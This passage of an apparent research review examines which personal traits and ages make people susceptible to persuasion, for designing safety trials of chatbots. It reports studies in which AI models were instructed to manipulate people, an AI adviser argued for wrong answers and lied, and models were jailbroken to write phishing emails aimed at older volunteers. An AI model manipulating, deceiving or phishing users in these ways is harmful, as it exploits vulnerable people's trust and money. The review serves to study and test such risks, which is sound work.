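A third message might be hard to follow but also hard to argue against, such as a detailed, accurate account of the fund's tax advantages. If reception equals knowledge, t, and yielding drops only slightly as knowledge rises, to 1 − 0.2t, experts are the most susceptible.

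| Knowledge (t) | Technical pitch | Simple pitch | Technical and hard to fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

A different group is most susceptible to each message, even though everyone's knowledge stays the same across the columns. A tester who tried only the simple pitch would conclude that expertise protects people, and would then leave experts out when testing a model that writes sophisticated financial analysis.

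Curved relationships are also easy to miss. Suppose knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a tester compares the more and less knowledgeable halves of a sample. With the technical pitch, the average probability of influence is 0.167 in both halves, so the comparison shows no effect of knowledge. But the average is 0.247 in the middle fifth, nearly three times the 0.087 in the top and bottom fifths. Testers who expect a curve need to include at least three levels of a trait. In this example, recruiting only from the extremes would leave out the people most likely to be influenced.

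A chatbot can change the shape of McGuire's curve during a conversation. A leaflet loses readers who don't understand it, but a chatbot can rephrase a point until the person understands it. Under his model, this raises reception most among people who would otherwise have missed the message, which makes them more susceptible. The chatbot can also answer an expert's objections one by one, which makes people at the other end of the scale more likely to yield.

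In a 1992 meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, Rhodes and Wood tested McGuire's predictions about intelligence and self-esteem. More intelligent people were harder to influence. People with moderate self-esteem changed more than people with low or high self-esteem. That fits McGuire's model if people with low self-esteem tend to be too withdrawn or distracted to take a message in, while people with high self-esteem are too sure of their own opinions to yield. It also complicates Janis's early finding that persuasion works best on people with low self-esteem.

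McGuire's model is hard to disprove because researchers can choose values for reception and yielding after seeing their results, to fit a rising, falling or curved relationship between a trait and persuasion. A fair test has to measure reception separately, for example by quizzing participants on what the message said before asking whether they agree. Testers could easily add such a quiz to a chatbot trial.

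The model also leaves out people who agree with a message they haven't understood. Chaiken emphasised that people often rely on simple rules, and trusting experts is one. The table gives a customer with no financial knowledge zero chance of falling for the technical pitch, but he might buy the fund because the pitch sounds too clever for him to judge.

### Need for cognition and the quality of arguments

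Petty and Cacioppo developed their *elaboration likelihood model* to explain both kinds of persuasion. Elaboration is how carefully a person thinks about the information relevant to an issue. For example, one person might judge a proposal for tax reform by going to the library, consulting tax lawyers and reworking her own taxes under the new rules. Another might approve of it because he trusts the official who announced it. In their model, the first person takes the *central route* to persuasion, where the merits of the arguments decide the outcome. The second takes the *peripheral route*, relying on a cue such as the speaker's credibility or attractiveness. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

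How carefully people think about a message depends on their motivation and ability. A customer may lack motivation because little money is at stake, or ability because the television is on or the subject is unfamiliar. As motivation or ability falls, people rely more on cues and less on arguments. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that opinions formed by thinking through the arguments (the central route) last longer, resist counter-arguments better and predict behaviour better. Two customers whose opinions shift equally during a chat may therefore be at very different risk a month later, and a trial that measures opinions only at the end of the conversation can't detect that difference.

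Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys complex and deliberate thinking, and it is one of the things that motivate people to elaborate. Psychologists measure it with a questionnaire about that enjoyment, not a test of skill. In two experiments published as *Central and Peripheral Routes to Persuasion* (1986), Cacioppo, Petty and colleagues found that people who score high are more likely to think through the relevant information.

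Under the model, people with a high need for cognition can be easier or harder to persuade than others, depending on the quality of the argument. For example, a good argument might move them by 8 points and a poor one by 0, while people with a low need for cognition move by 5 and 3 points. Both groups move by an average of 4 points, but people with a high need for cognition would look more susceptible in a trial with good arguments and less susceptible in a trial with poor ones. Druckman criticised Coppock for not examining this kind of difference.

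Cacioppo, Petty and Morris ran the classic test in 1983. They chose students from the top and bottom thirds of the need for cognition scale and gave them either strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. Both groups found the strong arguments more convincing, but the gap was wider among students with a high need for cognition.

Attempts to replicate this result have had mixed outcomes. One with more than 2,300 participants found no sign that need for cognition made a difference. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then revised the procedure and reproduced the original pattern. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, tried the revised procedure at nine sites with 1,219 participants. They also found the effect, but it was far smaller. Its f², which compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left unexplained,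 was 0.025, whereas the 1983 result works out at about 0.2. They could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the one that had failed, but they still recommend using it with large samples.

An ordinary trial could detect an effect of that size. With an f² of 0.025, about 315 participants give an 80% chance of detecting it. With an f² of 0.006, the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, the same chance requires about 1,300. But these experiments compared arguments that researchers had designed to be clearly strong or clearly weak. Arguments from two versions of a chatbot are likely to differ less in strength, so detecting the same interaction would take more people.

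The word "strong" is also a problem, because researchers in this tradition call an argument strong if it produces mostly favourable thoughts in people who consider it carefully. *A Normative and Empirical Approach to Petty and Cacioppo's 'Strong' and 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) quotes the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe, who objects that this definition makes it no discovery that strong arguments persuade careful thinkers. He compares it to finding out that bachelors are unmarried. The objection is fair, but it applies less to the research on need for cognition, because the definition doesn't guarantee that a questionnaire about enjoying thought will identify the people who think carefully about exams.

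The definition also matters to safety testers because a strong argument in this sense need not be true. A chatbot could invent an audit of the risky fund, with plausible figures, and a customer who considered it carefully would find it convincing. People with a high need for cognition might then be more susceptible than people who never looked at the figures, so it would be a mistake to leave them out of a test of a model that makes things up.

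The encyclopedia entry *Need for Cognition* notes that people who score low on this trait can think as much and as well as high scorers when a situation strongly calls for effort. A crowd worker deciding how to invest a hypothetical £1,000 has little reason to try, but the retired teacher with £200,000 in his pension pot may think about investments even if he dislikes it. The trait could therefore have a clear effect in a low-stakes trial and very little effect on the decisions that testers care about.

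People who think hard about an argument can still be biased. Petty and Cacioppo allow for this with biased elaboration, in which a person's existing attitude steers their thoughts. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) reports three experiments in which people's prior beliefs about a political topic affected their judgement of an argument more than its quality did. A tester who recruits for need for cognition but doesn't ask participants what they already believe will miss the more important factor.

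### Cognitive reflection and false claims

Other psychologists have tried to measure thinking style with problems instead of questions about preferences. Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, introduced in 2005, measures *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to stop and check the first answer that comes to mind. It has three short problems, each with a wrong answer that people think of quickly. In the best known, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the bat alone would then cost $1.10.

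*Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) reports two studies in which 3,446 Mechanical Turk workers took the Cognitive Reflection Test and rated the accuracy of news headlines. People with higher scores found fake headlines less believable and were better at telling them from real ones. This was true even of headlines that suited their own politics, which counts against the idea that clever people mainly use their reasoning to defend their side.

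High scorers on the test were less likely to believe implausible headlines but more likely to believe plausible ones. Similarly, people high in need for cognition are more persuaded by good arguments. A model that writes plausible falsehoods could therefore deceive people who score as careful on either measure.

The headline studies asked participants to rate claims, but had no control group to show what people would have thought without seeing them. They therefore measured belief rather than change in belief, which makes them weak evidence about susceptibility. Someone who is good at dismissing an absurd headline may still be persuaded over an hour of friendly conversation. The Cognitive Reflection Test also partly measures arithmetic, and experienced panel members have often seen its bat-and-ball problem before, which inflates their scores. However, Bialek and Pennycook reported in 2018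 that repeated exposure did not noticeably weaken the test's ability to predict other outcomes.

### A questionnaire for susceptibility

Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018), in *We will make you like our research*, tried to measure general persuadability, as the Yale researchers had. They were mainly interested in *scam compliance*, whether a person goes along with a fraudulent offer. Their Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, StP-II, combines questions from existing questionnaires on traits that earlier work had linked to fraud or persuasion.

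They began with nearly 140 questions and gave them to Mechanical Turk workers between late 2013 and early 2014. After removing duplicates and unusable responses they had 779 participants, almost all born in India or the United States. They split this sample into a main group of 500 and a second group of 279, dropped questions that didn't fit with the others, and used factor analysis, which finds sets of questions that people tend to answer in similar ways. This left 54 questions in ten subscales, and the same ten groupings appeared in both parts of the sample. The reliability of the whole scale was about 0.94 in each. (Reliability here means how consistently the questions rank the same people, with 1 as the maximum.)

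Modic and colleagues tested whether a questionnaire measures susceptibility, which consistent answers don't show. They advertised a survey on the BBC Future website in October 2014 and analysed 6,609 responses. They described ten kinds of fraud, including fake lotteries, romance scams and suspiciously cheap accommodation, and asked respondents how believable such offers had seemed, whether they had responded to any in the past three years, and whether they had lost anything as a result. About 42% had responded to at least one, and 22% had lost something.

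The table gives the odds ratio for each subscale, with the others held constant. A ratio of 1.37 means each additional point on the subscale multiplies the odds of the outcome by 1.37, and a ratio of 1.00 means the odds don't change. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5% threshold.

| Subscale | Subject of the questions | Found a scam believable | Responded | Lost something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
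| Premeditation | Weighing future consequences | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Consistency | Sticking to earlier choices | 1.07* | 1.06* | 1.02 |
| Sensation seeking | Novel and intense experiences | 1.14* | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Self-control | Resisting impulses | 1.23* | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Social influence | Other people's opinions | 1.37* | 1.10* | 1.04 |
| Similarity | Being like or unlike others | 1.07* | 1.03 | 0.98 |
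| Risk preferences | Financial and ethical risks | 1.10 | 1.09* | 0.98 |
| Attitudes to advertising | Trust in its economic value | 1.07* | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Need for cognition | Enjoyment of thinking | 1.15* | 1.08* | 1.08 |
| Uniqueness | Unusual purchases | 1.19* | 1.17* | 1.07* |

Modic and colleagues report that nine subscales significantly predicted believing a scam and three predicted losing something to one, but they used a 10% significance threshold. At 5%, eight subscales predicted believing a scam and only uniqueness predicted losing something to one. With ten subscales tested, a single such result could easily be due to chance.

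Those figures for losses somewhat understate how much the scale matters, because the analysis also controls for whether a person found a scam believable and responded to it. If a trait leads people to answer scammers, and answering leads to losses, much of the trait's effect disappears from the last column. Controlling for these steps also makes the analysis as a whole look better than it should. It explains about 31% of the variation in losses by one common measure, but most of that comes from whether a person responded. Responding multiplies the odds of a loss by almost 12, since it is hard to lose money to a scammer without answering.

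In a simpler comparison with each outcome, the overall StP-II score accounts for about 2% of the variation in whether people found a scam believable or responded, and just under 1% of the variation in whether they lost anything. If scores follow a bell curve and risk rises steadily with them, about 27% of the highest-scoring fifth would have lost something to a scam, compared with 22% of all respondents. The score is therefore useful for studying why fraud works, but of little use for picking out likely victims.

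Even this modest link may not mean that personality affects vulnerability to fraud, because respondents filled in the scale after their experiences with scammers. Someone who has just lost £500 may describe himself as more cautious than he used to be, or less in control. The sample was also unusual, since respondents volunteered through a science and technology site, 71% were men and 76% had a university degree. Modic and colleagues acknowledge that the scale's predictive power is mostly modest and that their data don't establish that it works outside fraud.

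A rival questionnaire asks about particular tactics. *The Susceptibility to Persuasion Strategies Among Arab Muslims* used a 26-item scale based on six strategies that the psychologist Robert Cialdini identified: reciprocity, commitment, liking, scarcity, consensus and authority. People rate statements such as "I am very inclined to listen to authority figures". This assumes that they know what persuades them, but someone who takes pride in being independent may still believe a confident expert. The scale can still help match people to tactics. For example, people who score high on scarcity are the obvious group for testing the effect of a chatbot's invented deadline.

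### Recruiting by these measures

A trait can be related to persuasion but predict it too weakly to be useful for selecting participants. The overall StP-II score correlated at about 0.25 with how believable people found the scams, which was the scale's best result. Suppose the score predicted susceptibility to a chatbot equally well, and both followed bell curves. If a tester recruited the highest-scoring 2% of a panel, only about 7 in 100 recruits would be among the most susceptible 2% of people. In the previous section's example, even an oversample in which one person in five was highly susceptible was too diluted to give a clear result.

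StP-II is therefore not sound enough to use for recruiting participants. It takes only a few minutes, so researchers can still give it before the conversation and check whether it predicts who is persuaded, as some chatbot experiments have done. They should state beforehand which subscale they expect to matter.

Need for cognition is a better basis for recruitment if the trial varies the quality of the chatbot's arguments and uses a full-length questionnaire. Argument quality has to vary because the theory predicts a difference in how people respond to good and bad arguments, not in how far they move overall. The questionnaire's length matters because the six need for cognition items in StP-II had a reliability of just 0.68 in the BBC sample; an 18-item version has existed since 1984. Cognitive reflection suits trials of false claims, and participants can't raise their score by describing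 themselves flatteringly. The evidence doesn't justify using either measure alone to identify "vulnerable users".

A meta-analysis supports the findings on intelligence and self-esteem, but the self-esteem result means that a tester would have to recruit low, middle and high scorers, because the lowest scorers are probably not the most susceptible. For all of these traits, recruiting across the whole range is safer than recruiting only people who seem gullible. Someone who enjoys thinking and checks his first answer may resist a fake deadline but fall for a fabricated audit.

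## Age: opinion change, scams and the case of children

Age is the easiest trait to recruit by, because people know how old they are and panels already record it. Older people have contradictory reputations for being set in their ways and for being easily fooled. Visser and Krosnick (1998), in *Development of Attitude Strength Over the Life Cycle*, found that people expect openness to attitude change to decline steadily through life, but the study's own data contradicted this. American lawmakers have acted on the belief that older people are easily fooled. *The Age of Fraud* (Toomey, 2023) describes a series of laws that protect older people as a class from scams, for instance by letting banks rapidly freeze their accounts. Legislators passed these laws without a thorough understanding of whether older people fall victim more often.

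### Openness to new opinions

Researchers have proposed three main hypotheses about how openness to new opinions changes with age. Under the *increasing persistence* hypothesis, people are most open as young adults and gradually become less open as they gain experience and surround themselves with like-minded people. Under the *impressionable years* hypothesis, openness drops sharply after early adulthood and then stays low. The *life stages* hypothesis adds a rise in old age, when friends die, people's roles change and mental decline makes it harder to argue back. If openness does rise again, testing a chatbot on an online panel of mostly working-age adults will underestimate its effect on people like the retired teacher.

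Much of the early evidence came from surveys that asked the same people the same questions more than once. Krosnick and Alwin (1989) analysed American election surveys of this kind and found that attitudes were least stable between 18 and 25 and more stable at every later age. The oldest respondents' answers shifted more than those of the middle-aged, but this was because their answers contained more random error, not because they were more open to change. For example, someone who mishears a question in only one interview will appear to have changed their mind.

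A person with stable attitudes may still be easy to persuade if nobody has tried. A student who has just left home is exposed to more new arguments than a retired man who sees the same four friends every week, though the two may be equally susceptible. *Opening "Openness to Change"* held exposure constant by studying reactions to the Watergate scandal, and still found that young adults were more sensitive to new information.

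Visser and Krosnick used a more direct test, giving everyone the same reason to change their minds. In a 1996 telephone survey of 1,511 American adults, interviewers described an imaginary war and asked whether the United States should intervene. They then asked whether respondents would change their minds if the United Nations recommended the opposite, and 46% said they would. Willingness to change fell with age until about 60 and then rose. According to the published coefficients, an 18-year-old was about 15 percentage points more likely to say they would change their mind than someone in their early sixties, and about 9 points more likely than someone aged 89.

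Some respondents may only have wanted to please the interviewer. A survey of 1,113 people in the San Francisco Bay Area helps to rule this out, because it also measured how much participants cared about being accepted. Interviewers challenged their views on four policies about race, such as anti-discrimination laws in housing, and 73% changed their answer on at least one. People who cared more about acceptance changed their answers more often, but the age pattern remained after the researchers accounted for this.

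A third survey, of 505 adults in Ohio, used no counter-arguments. Respondents answered detailed questions about the possible consequences of global warming, and the researchers randomly chose whether to ask for their overall opinion before or after these questions. Thinking about the consequences made people more negative about warming, especially the youngest and the oldest. In both the Bay Area and Ohio, people around 50 changed their opinions least, and the oldest changed theirs more than the youngest.

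The evidence for a rise late in life is decent, but the rise is modest. Across the three surveys, the bend in the curve had a standardised effect size of 0.12, and psychologists conventionally call even 0.2 small. In the 1996 survey, the bend was significant only at the lenient 10% level. The researchers fitted a parabola, which bends evenly along its whole length, so a steep fall among young adults can make the curve rise among the oldest, where surveys usually have few respondents. But a more flexible curve did not fit significantly better, and Visser and other colleagues later found the same U shape in further large samples.

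In three further studies, Visser and Krosnick found that middle-aged people attach more importance to their attitudes, feel more certain of them and believe they know more about the subject than younger or older people do. This may be why their opinions change least. These likely reasons are more useful to a tester than the curve itself, because a tester can ask about them in a minute or two and the answers will sometimes differ from what a person's age would predict. For example, a retired teacher who has followed the markets for forty years may be surer of his views on investment than most people of 45.

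### Who loses money to scams

People risk nothing when they answer an opinion survey, so fraud records are a useful second source. But an age group's reported losses depend on how often scammers contact its members, what share of those contacted pay, how much they pay and how many victims report the loss. Of these, only the share who pay after being contacted resembles susceptibility.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, compares how often different age groups report losing money to fraud and how much they lose. In 2024, people aged 60 and over reported losses at a lower rate than people aged 18 to 59, according to the FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025). In 2021, the younger group was 34% more likely to report a loss, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FTC data* (2022).

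Older people who lose money to scams typically lose more than younger people do. Their median reported loss in 2024 was $900, and among people aged 80 and over it was $1,650. *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting* (Novak, 2026) reports that the median for those 80 and over rose to $2,000 in 2025. People in their twenties had a median loss of $305 that year, according to *Americans Under 30 Lost Nearly $500M to Scams in 2025*.

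These medians don't show that a few large losses account for most of the money. Older Americans reported losing about $3 billion in 2025, five times as much as in 2020, according to *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026). About 123,000 of their reports mentioned a loss. Only 6% of those reports involved more than $100,000, but they made up 70% of the money, an average of roughly $280,000 each. A trial that measured the average response of pensioners could easily miss the few who would lose the most.

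The effect of age also depends on the type of scam. The table shows how likely older adults were to report a loss in 2024 compared with younger adults, adjusted for group size.

| Type of scam | Older adults' chance of reporting a loss, relative to younger adults |
|---|---|
| Tech support | 5 times as high |
| Prize, sweepstakes or lottery | 2.7 times as high |
| Romance | 1.4 times as high |
| Government impersonation | 1.4 times as high |
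| Online shopping | Lower |
| Investment | Much lower |
| Job | Much lower |

Older people are much less likely than younger people to report losing money to investment scams, but they lose more in total to these scams than to any other kind. A tester who counted only how many people fall for them would wrongly conclude that older people don't need protection.

### Who reports a scam

These figures all come from people who chose to file a report, and most victims don't. The FTC cites research in which 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. Rijo notes that 46% of fraud reports in 2025 included the person's age. The FTC estimates that fraud cost older Americans between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion that year. The range is wide mainly because it is unclear how many people with very large losses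 don't report them.

A small difference in reporting habits could account for the difference between age groups. If 5% of younger victims report their loss but only 3.7% of older victims do, the 34% gap disappears. Older victims might well keep quiet out of shame or fear that their children will take over their finances.

Older people also seem to report fraud more readily than others. About 74% of their fraud reports in 2024 mentioned no loss, and they filed such reports at a much higher rate than younger adults did. If they report losses just as readily, the true gap is larger than it looks. But the same pattern could arise if they are better at spotting scams. The design of the reporting form can also change the figures. After the FTC made its reporting website easier to use, the economists Grosz and Raval found that older adults' share of reporters grew more than any other age group's,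 though this may be partly because more of them filled in their age.

*Younger Illinoisans get scammed more often* (Shimpi) charts FTC data for Illinois in 2025. Among people who filed a fraud report, 41.5% of those aged 19 and under had lost money, compared with 16.0% of those aged 80 and over. Because these are shares of people who filed a report, they don't show that younger people get scammed more often. The share among the oldest is low partly because so many older people report scams they avoided.

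The data on people aged 80 and over also depend partly on their families. Someone else, such as a son or daughter, filed about 16% of the 2024 reports for this age group, and the median loss in those reports was $6,000. Small losses that the family never noticed are probably missing.

Surveys avoid some of these problems by asking people who haven't come forward, but their results conflict. In Toomey's study, people aged 25 to 35 engaged with scammers three times as much as older adults (Toomey, Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, 2022). Toomey suggests that years of public warnings may have made older people more cautious. The study surveyed some 600 Americans, mainly about COVID-19 scams, according to a review on the legal site Jotwell, which calls it not necessarily conclusive.

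The best evidence that older people are more susceptible to fraud is a representative survey from 2013 by the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, which DeLiema and colleagues (2018) cite. It found that older Americans were more likely to be targets of fraud and more likely to lose money when targeted. The second finding is especially important because it partly accounts for exposure to fraud attempts. In a more recent survey of 1,696 adults by AARP, an American organisation for older people, 41% of people aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of younger adults. But older people have had more years in which to be cheated, so this gap doesn't show who is easier to cheat today.

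Ross, Grossmann and Schryer (2014), in *Contrary to Psychological and Popular Opinion, There Is No Compelling Evidence*, reviewed the research and rejected the claim that older people are disproportionately victims of consumer fraud. They argue that psychologists had generalised too readily from laboratory findings of mental decline, and may have underestimated the protection that comes with age. Someone who has dealt with salesmen for fifty years may recognise a bad offer even if their memory has declined. The newer records fit this conclusion on the number of victims, but they don't justify leaving older people out of tests, because a group can be cheated less often and still suffer the largest losses.

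### Phishing emails to older volunteers

Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away information. Experiments with harmless imitations come closer to measuring susceptibility than fraud records do, because researchers decide who receives which message and can see every click.

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers. The volunteers came from a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state, and had agreed to take part in a study about emails. Each received one to three emails, and anyone who clicked landed on a page that explained the study. Twelve participants (11%) clicked, a success rate of 4.5% across the 268 emails sent. One was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently almost lost money in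 a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

With so few participants, the true rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 18%. It may be higher among older people in general. Members of a computer club probably know more about fake emails than most people their age, and Heiding and Lermen acknowledge that people who have signed up for a study about emails may be unusually cautious. Several more things would also have to happen before someone who clicked lost money.

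The experiment had no younger group, so it can't show whether older people are easier to fool. Comparing it with an earlier test that didn't focus on older people doesn't solve this, because click rates also depend heavily on the message. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), 54% of recipients clicked on fully AI-generated emails, the same share as for emails by human experts, while 12% clicked on control emails. The successful emails used information about the recipient. The lower click rate in the newer experiment therefore doesn't show that older people are five times as resistant.

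Lin and colleagues (2019) compared age groups in *Susceptibility to Spear-Phishing Emails*. They sent 100 young and 58 older internet users a simulated phishing email every day for 21 days, and 43% of the participants fell for at least one. Older women were the most susceptible group. Young people clicked less as the study went on, but older people did not. This is a good reason to run chatbot trials for longer than one conversation, since two groups that look alike on the first day may differ after three weeks. However, the 58 older participants included too few women to give a reliable estimate for that group.

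### What to measure instead of birth year

Wealth probably explains much of the difference in the size of losses. Baby boomers, aged about 62 to 80, hold about 51% of American wealth, while millennials hold 11%, according to figures Novak cites. A scammer who empties a bank account takes more from a richer victim, regardless of how gullible the victim is. Testers who want to estimate harm should therefore ask participants how much money they control and whether anyone else would have to approve a large payment.

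Being unfamiliar with technology can raise or lower a person's risk. A fake tech support call depends on the victim not knowing what a real computer fault looks like, which may help explain why this scam has the largest age gap in the table. But someone who avoids computers also avoids chatbots, and so can't be harmed by talking to one. People aged 80 and over lost far more money in 2024 to scams that began with a phone call than to any other kind. If chatbots begin to make such calls, a person's experience with typed chatbots will be a poor guide to their exposure. Novak points out that the FTC's latest report on older adults has no data on scams that use AI.

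Isolation matters partly because of who is available to give a second opinion. Older victims told FTC staff that threats of legal action had made them act before they could consult family or friends. A participant's living arrangements are only a rough guide to this, since a widow may phone her sister before every big decision while a married man hides his investments from his wife. It is better to ask whom a person would consult, and then to give some participants the chance to do so during the trial. (Loneliness, the feeling of lacking company, is a separate trait with its own evidence from longer trials.)

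Cognitive decline shows most clearly why age is a crude measure of susceptibility. Suppose a chatbot moves people with early dementia by 10 points and everyone else by 1, and that 15% of people over 75 have early dementia but only 1% of people under 60. The average effect is then 2.35 points in the older group and 1.09 in the younger, a gap of 1.26 points, compared with 9 points between people with and without early dementia. With groups of equal size, detecting the age gap would take about 50 times as many participants. The tester would also wrongly conclude that older people in general are more susceptible, when 85% of the older group responded exactly like 99% of the younger group.

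Those numbers are invented, and Ross and colleagues' warning still applies, since a low score on a memory test may not lead to bad decisions in real life. Testers should therefore first measure knowledge of the topic and certainty about it, because both follow the same curve across adulthood as resistance to attitude change, and then give a short cognitive test to participants who are able to consent. They should still recruit people of all ages to get a wide spread on these traits, and compare at least three age groups, because the effect of age is probably curved.

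### Children and adolescents

The surveys of attitude change start at 18, when openness is already high, so they can't establish that a ten-year-old is more open still. Children know less about most subjects and have less practice at judging advice. They also have little money, and parents or teachers make many of their decisions. Influence trials that recruit through Mechanical Turk or Prolific can't provide the missing data on children, because both platforms admit only adults.

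For *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 about AI companions, which are chatbots that people talk to as they might to a friend. About 72% had used one at least once, and half said they distrusted the information or advice it gave. Trust was more common among 13- and 14-year-olds, at 27%, than among those aged 15 to 17, at 20%.

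This fits the idea that younger teenagers are more susceptible, but stated trust is weak evidence of influence. Few of the adults in Anthropic's experiment acknowledged that Claude's advice had influenced their decision. Teenagers who say they don't trust a companion may still do what it suggests, while some who do trust it may ask it only about homework.

*Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer et al., 2018) is one of the few experiments to compare how machines influence children and adults. It adapted a classic test of peer pressure in which people judge which of several lines matches another in length. The answer is obvious, but the rest of the group sometimes agrees on a wrong one. Adults gave in to other people but not to a group of small humanoid robots. The 43 children, aged seven to nine, did give in to the robots. Their accuracy fell from 87% alone to 75% with the robots, and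 their wrong answers usually matched the robots'.

The robots followed a script and were physically in the room, so the result may not carry over to a chatbot on a phone. The task also didn't involve the children's own beliefs or welfare. Still, the study shows that a machine with no effect on adults can influence children, which a trial with only adults can't reveal. Simulated conversations like those in ImpactBench can't show how a chatbot would affect children, because no child takes part in them.

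Researchers could repeat the line experiment with a chatbot instead of the robots, and with participants from about age eight to adulthood. Very little is at stake in judging lines, so the experiment would be easier to justify than a trial on money, health or friendship, though researchers would still need the parents' permission and the child's agreement. If the children followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often than the adults, a developer could no longer rely on a trial with adults to approve a model that teenagers use.

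## Experiments with people talking to AI: who changed their minds

The classic persuasion studies used essays, speeches and broadcasts. Since 2025, several research groups have instead had people talk to an AI and recorded some of their traits and how much their beliefs or choices changed. Such an experiment can show that a trait moderates the AI's influence if researchers measure the trait before the conversation, measure beliefs or choices before and after it, and compare the change with a control group's. Most of the experiments below lack at least one of these features.

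### What a difference between countries means

Google DeepMind's study of 10,101 people consisted of nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries. About a third of the participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked to the same model, given a hidden goal but instructed not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the results measure how much more effect a conversation has than one-sided reading.

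Participants thought their decisions had consequences. They could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus to support a civic organisation, stake a bonus on their investment strategy, or trade a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. They learned afterwards that the organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious.

Akbulut and colleagues report the results as *odds ratios*. In the finance studies, some participants initially preferred the fund that the AI or the cards would argue against. Of these, 327 switched after talking to the explicitly manipulative model and 175 didn't, so the odds of switching were 327 to 175, or 1.87. Among those who read the cards, the odds were 153 to 282, or 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.44. The share who switched was 65% with the AI and 35% with the cards, so it slightly less than doubled even though the odds more than tripled.

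The table compares the explicitly manipulative model with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and asterisks mark results whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing belief grew much stronger | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| Belief flipped to the promoted side | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Agreed to sign a petition or seek advice | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
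| Committed money | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |

The topic made a large difference. A developer that tested this model only on health would have found it barely more persuasive than a set of cards, though the health cards were also unusually persuasive. The AI generally changed people's beliefs more than what they did with their money, so a trial that measures only beliefs may overstate the effect on behaviour.

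Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to take the actions offered, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often.

This doesn't show that the AI had a larger or smaller effect in India, because each comparison combined everyone in a country, including the people who read cards. Suppose 60% of Indian participants sign a petition after talking to the AI and 50% after reading the cards, while the British figures are 40% and 30%. Indians sign more often, but the AI adds ten percentage points in both countries. Finding out whether the AI's effect differed between the countries would require comparing the AI and control groups within each one.

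Even if the AI's effect really differs between countries, that doesn't show which differences between their people cause it. For example, the AI might move people who trust AI by 8 points and everyone else by 2, in both India and Britain. If 70% of the Indian sample and 40% of the British sample trust AI, the average effects are 6.2 and 4.4 points. Nationality would seem to affect susceptibility, although the whole difference comes from trust in AI. Age, income, education, fluency in the language of the chat and experience with chatbots could all produce the same pattern, since crowd workers in the two countries may differ in each of them.

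The experiments also differed between countries. Indian participants discussed Indian policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with direct payments, and chose between funds with different returns. Starting opinions also affect who flips, because only people who begin on the opposite side can flip, and someone who starts at 49 on the 100-point scale has to move much less than someone who starts at 5.

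Researchers could separate some of these explanations by checking whether a national difference in the AI's effect shrinks once they account for individual traits. Akbulut and colleagues collected some of the data this would need. After the conversation, participants in the finance studies answered questions about their attitude to risk and took a three-question test on interest, inflation and diversification. Discussing two funds is unlikely to have taught them how inflation works, but it could have affected their answers on diversification, since a model promoting a broad fund might well explain the idea. The team aims to release its data, so others could run this analysis without recruiting new participants.

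### What a susceptibility questionnaire adds

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a questionnaire. Participants answered 30 questions that have a correct answer but tend to mislead people, such as whether a full bathtub overflows when the ice floating in it melts (it doesn't). They rated their confidence in each answer, discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and then answered those five again.

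In most conditions the adviser was an AI, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. It argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it and was allowed to lie. During the first four conversations it was always right, always wrong or right half the time, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant.

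The third experiment, with 420 psychology students, was the hardest for the AI because the last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. An AI that had given four wrong answers still talked 48% of students out of their correct answer to the last question if nobody had told them about its mistakes, and 21% if they had learned the correct answer after each conversation. When this feedback instead confirmed that the AI had been right four times in a row, 67% gave up a correct answer at the AI's urging.

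Students in the first three experiments also filled in StP-II, the susceptibility questionnaire by Modic and colleagues. Each additional standard deviation on the scale went with 3.9 percentage points more persuasion. Most of this came from the need for cognition subscale; students who enjoyed effortful thinking less were easier to persuade. After a correction for testing ten subscales, the link with need for cognition was significant for changes in confidence and just missed significance for changes of answer. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability gave more accurate initial answers but were no harder to persuade.

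The rest of the experiment provides a scale for judging those 3.9 points:

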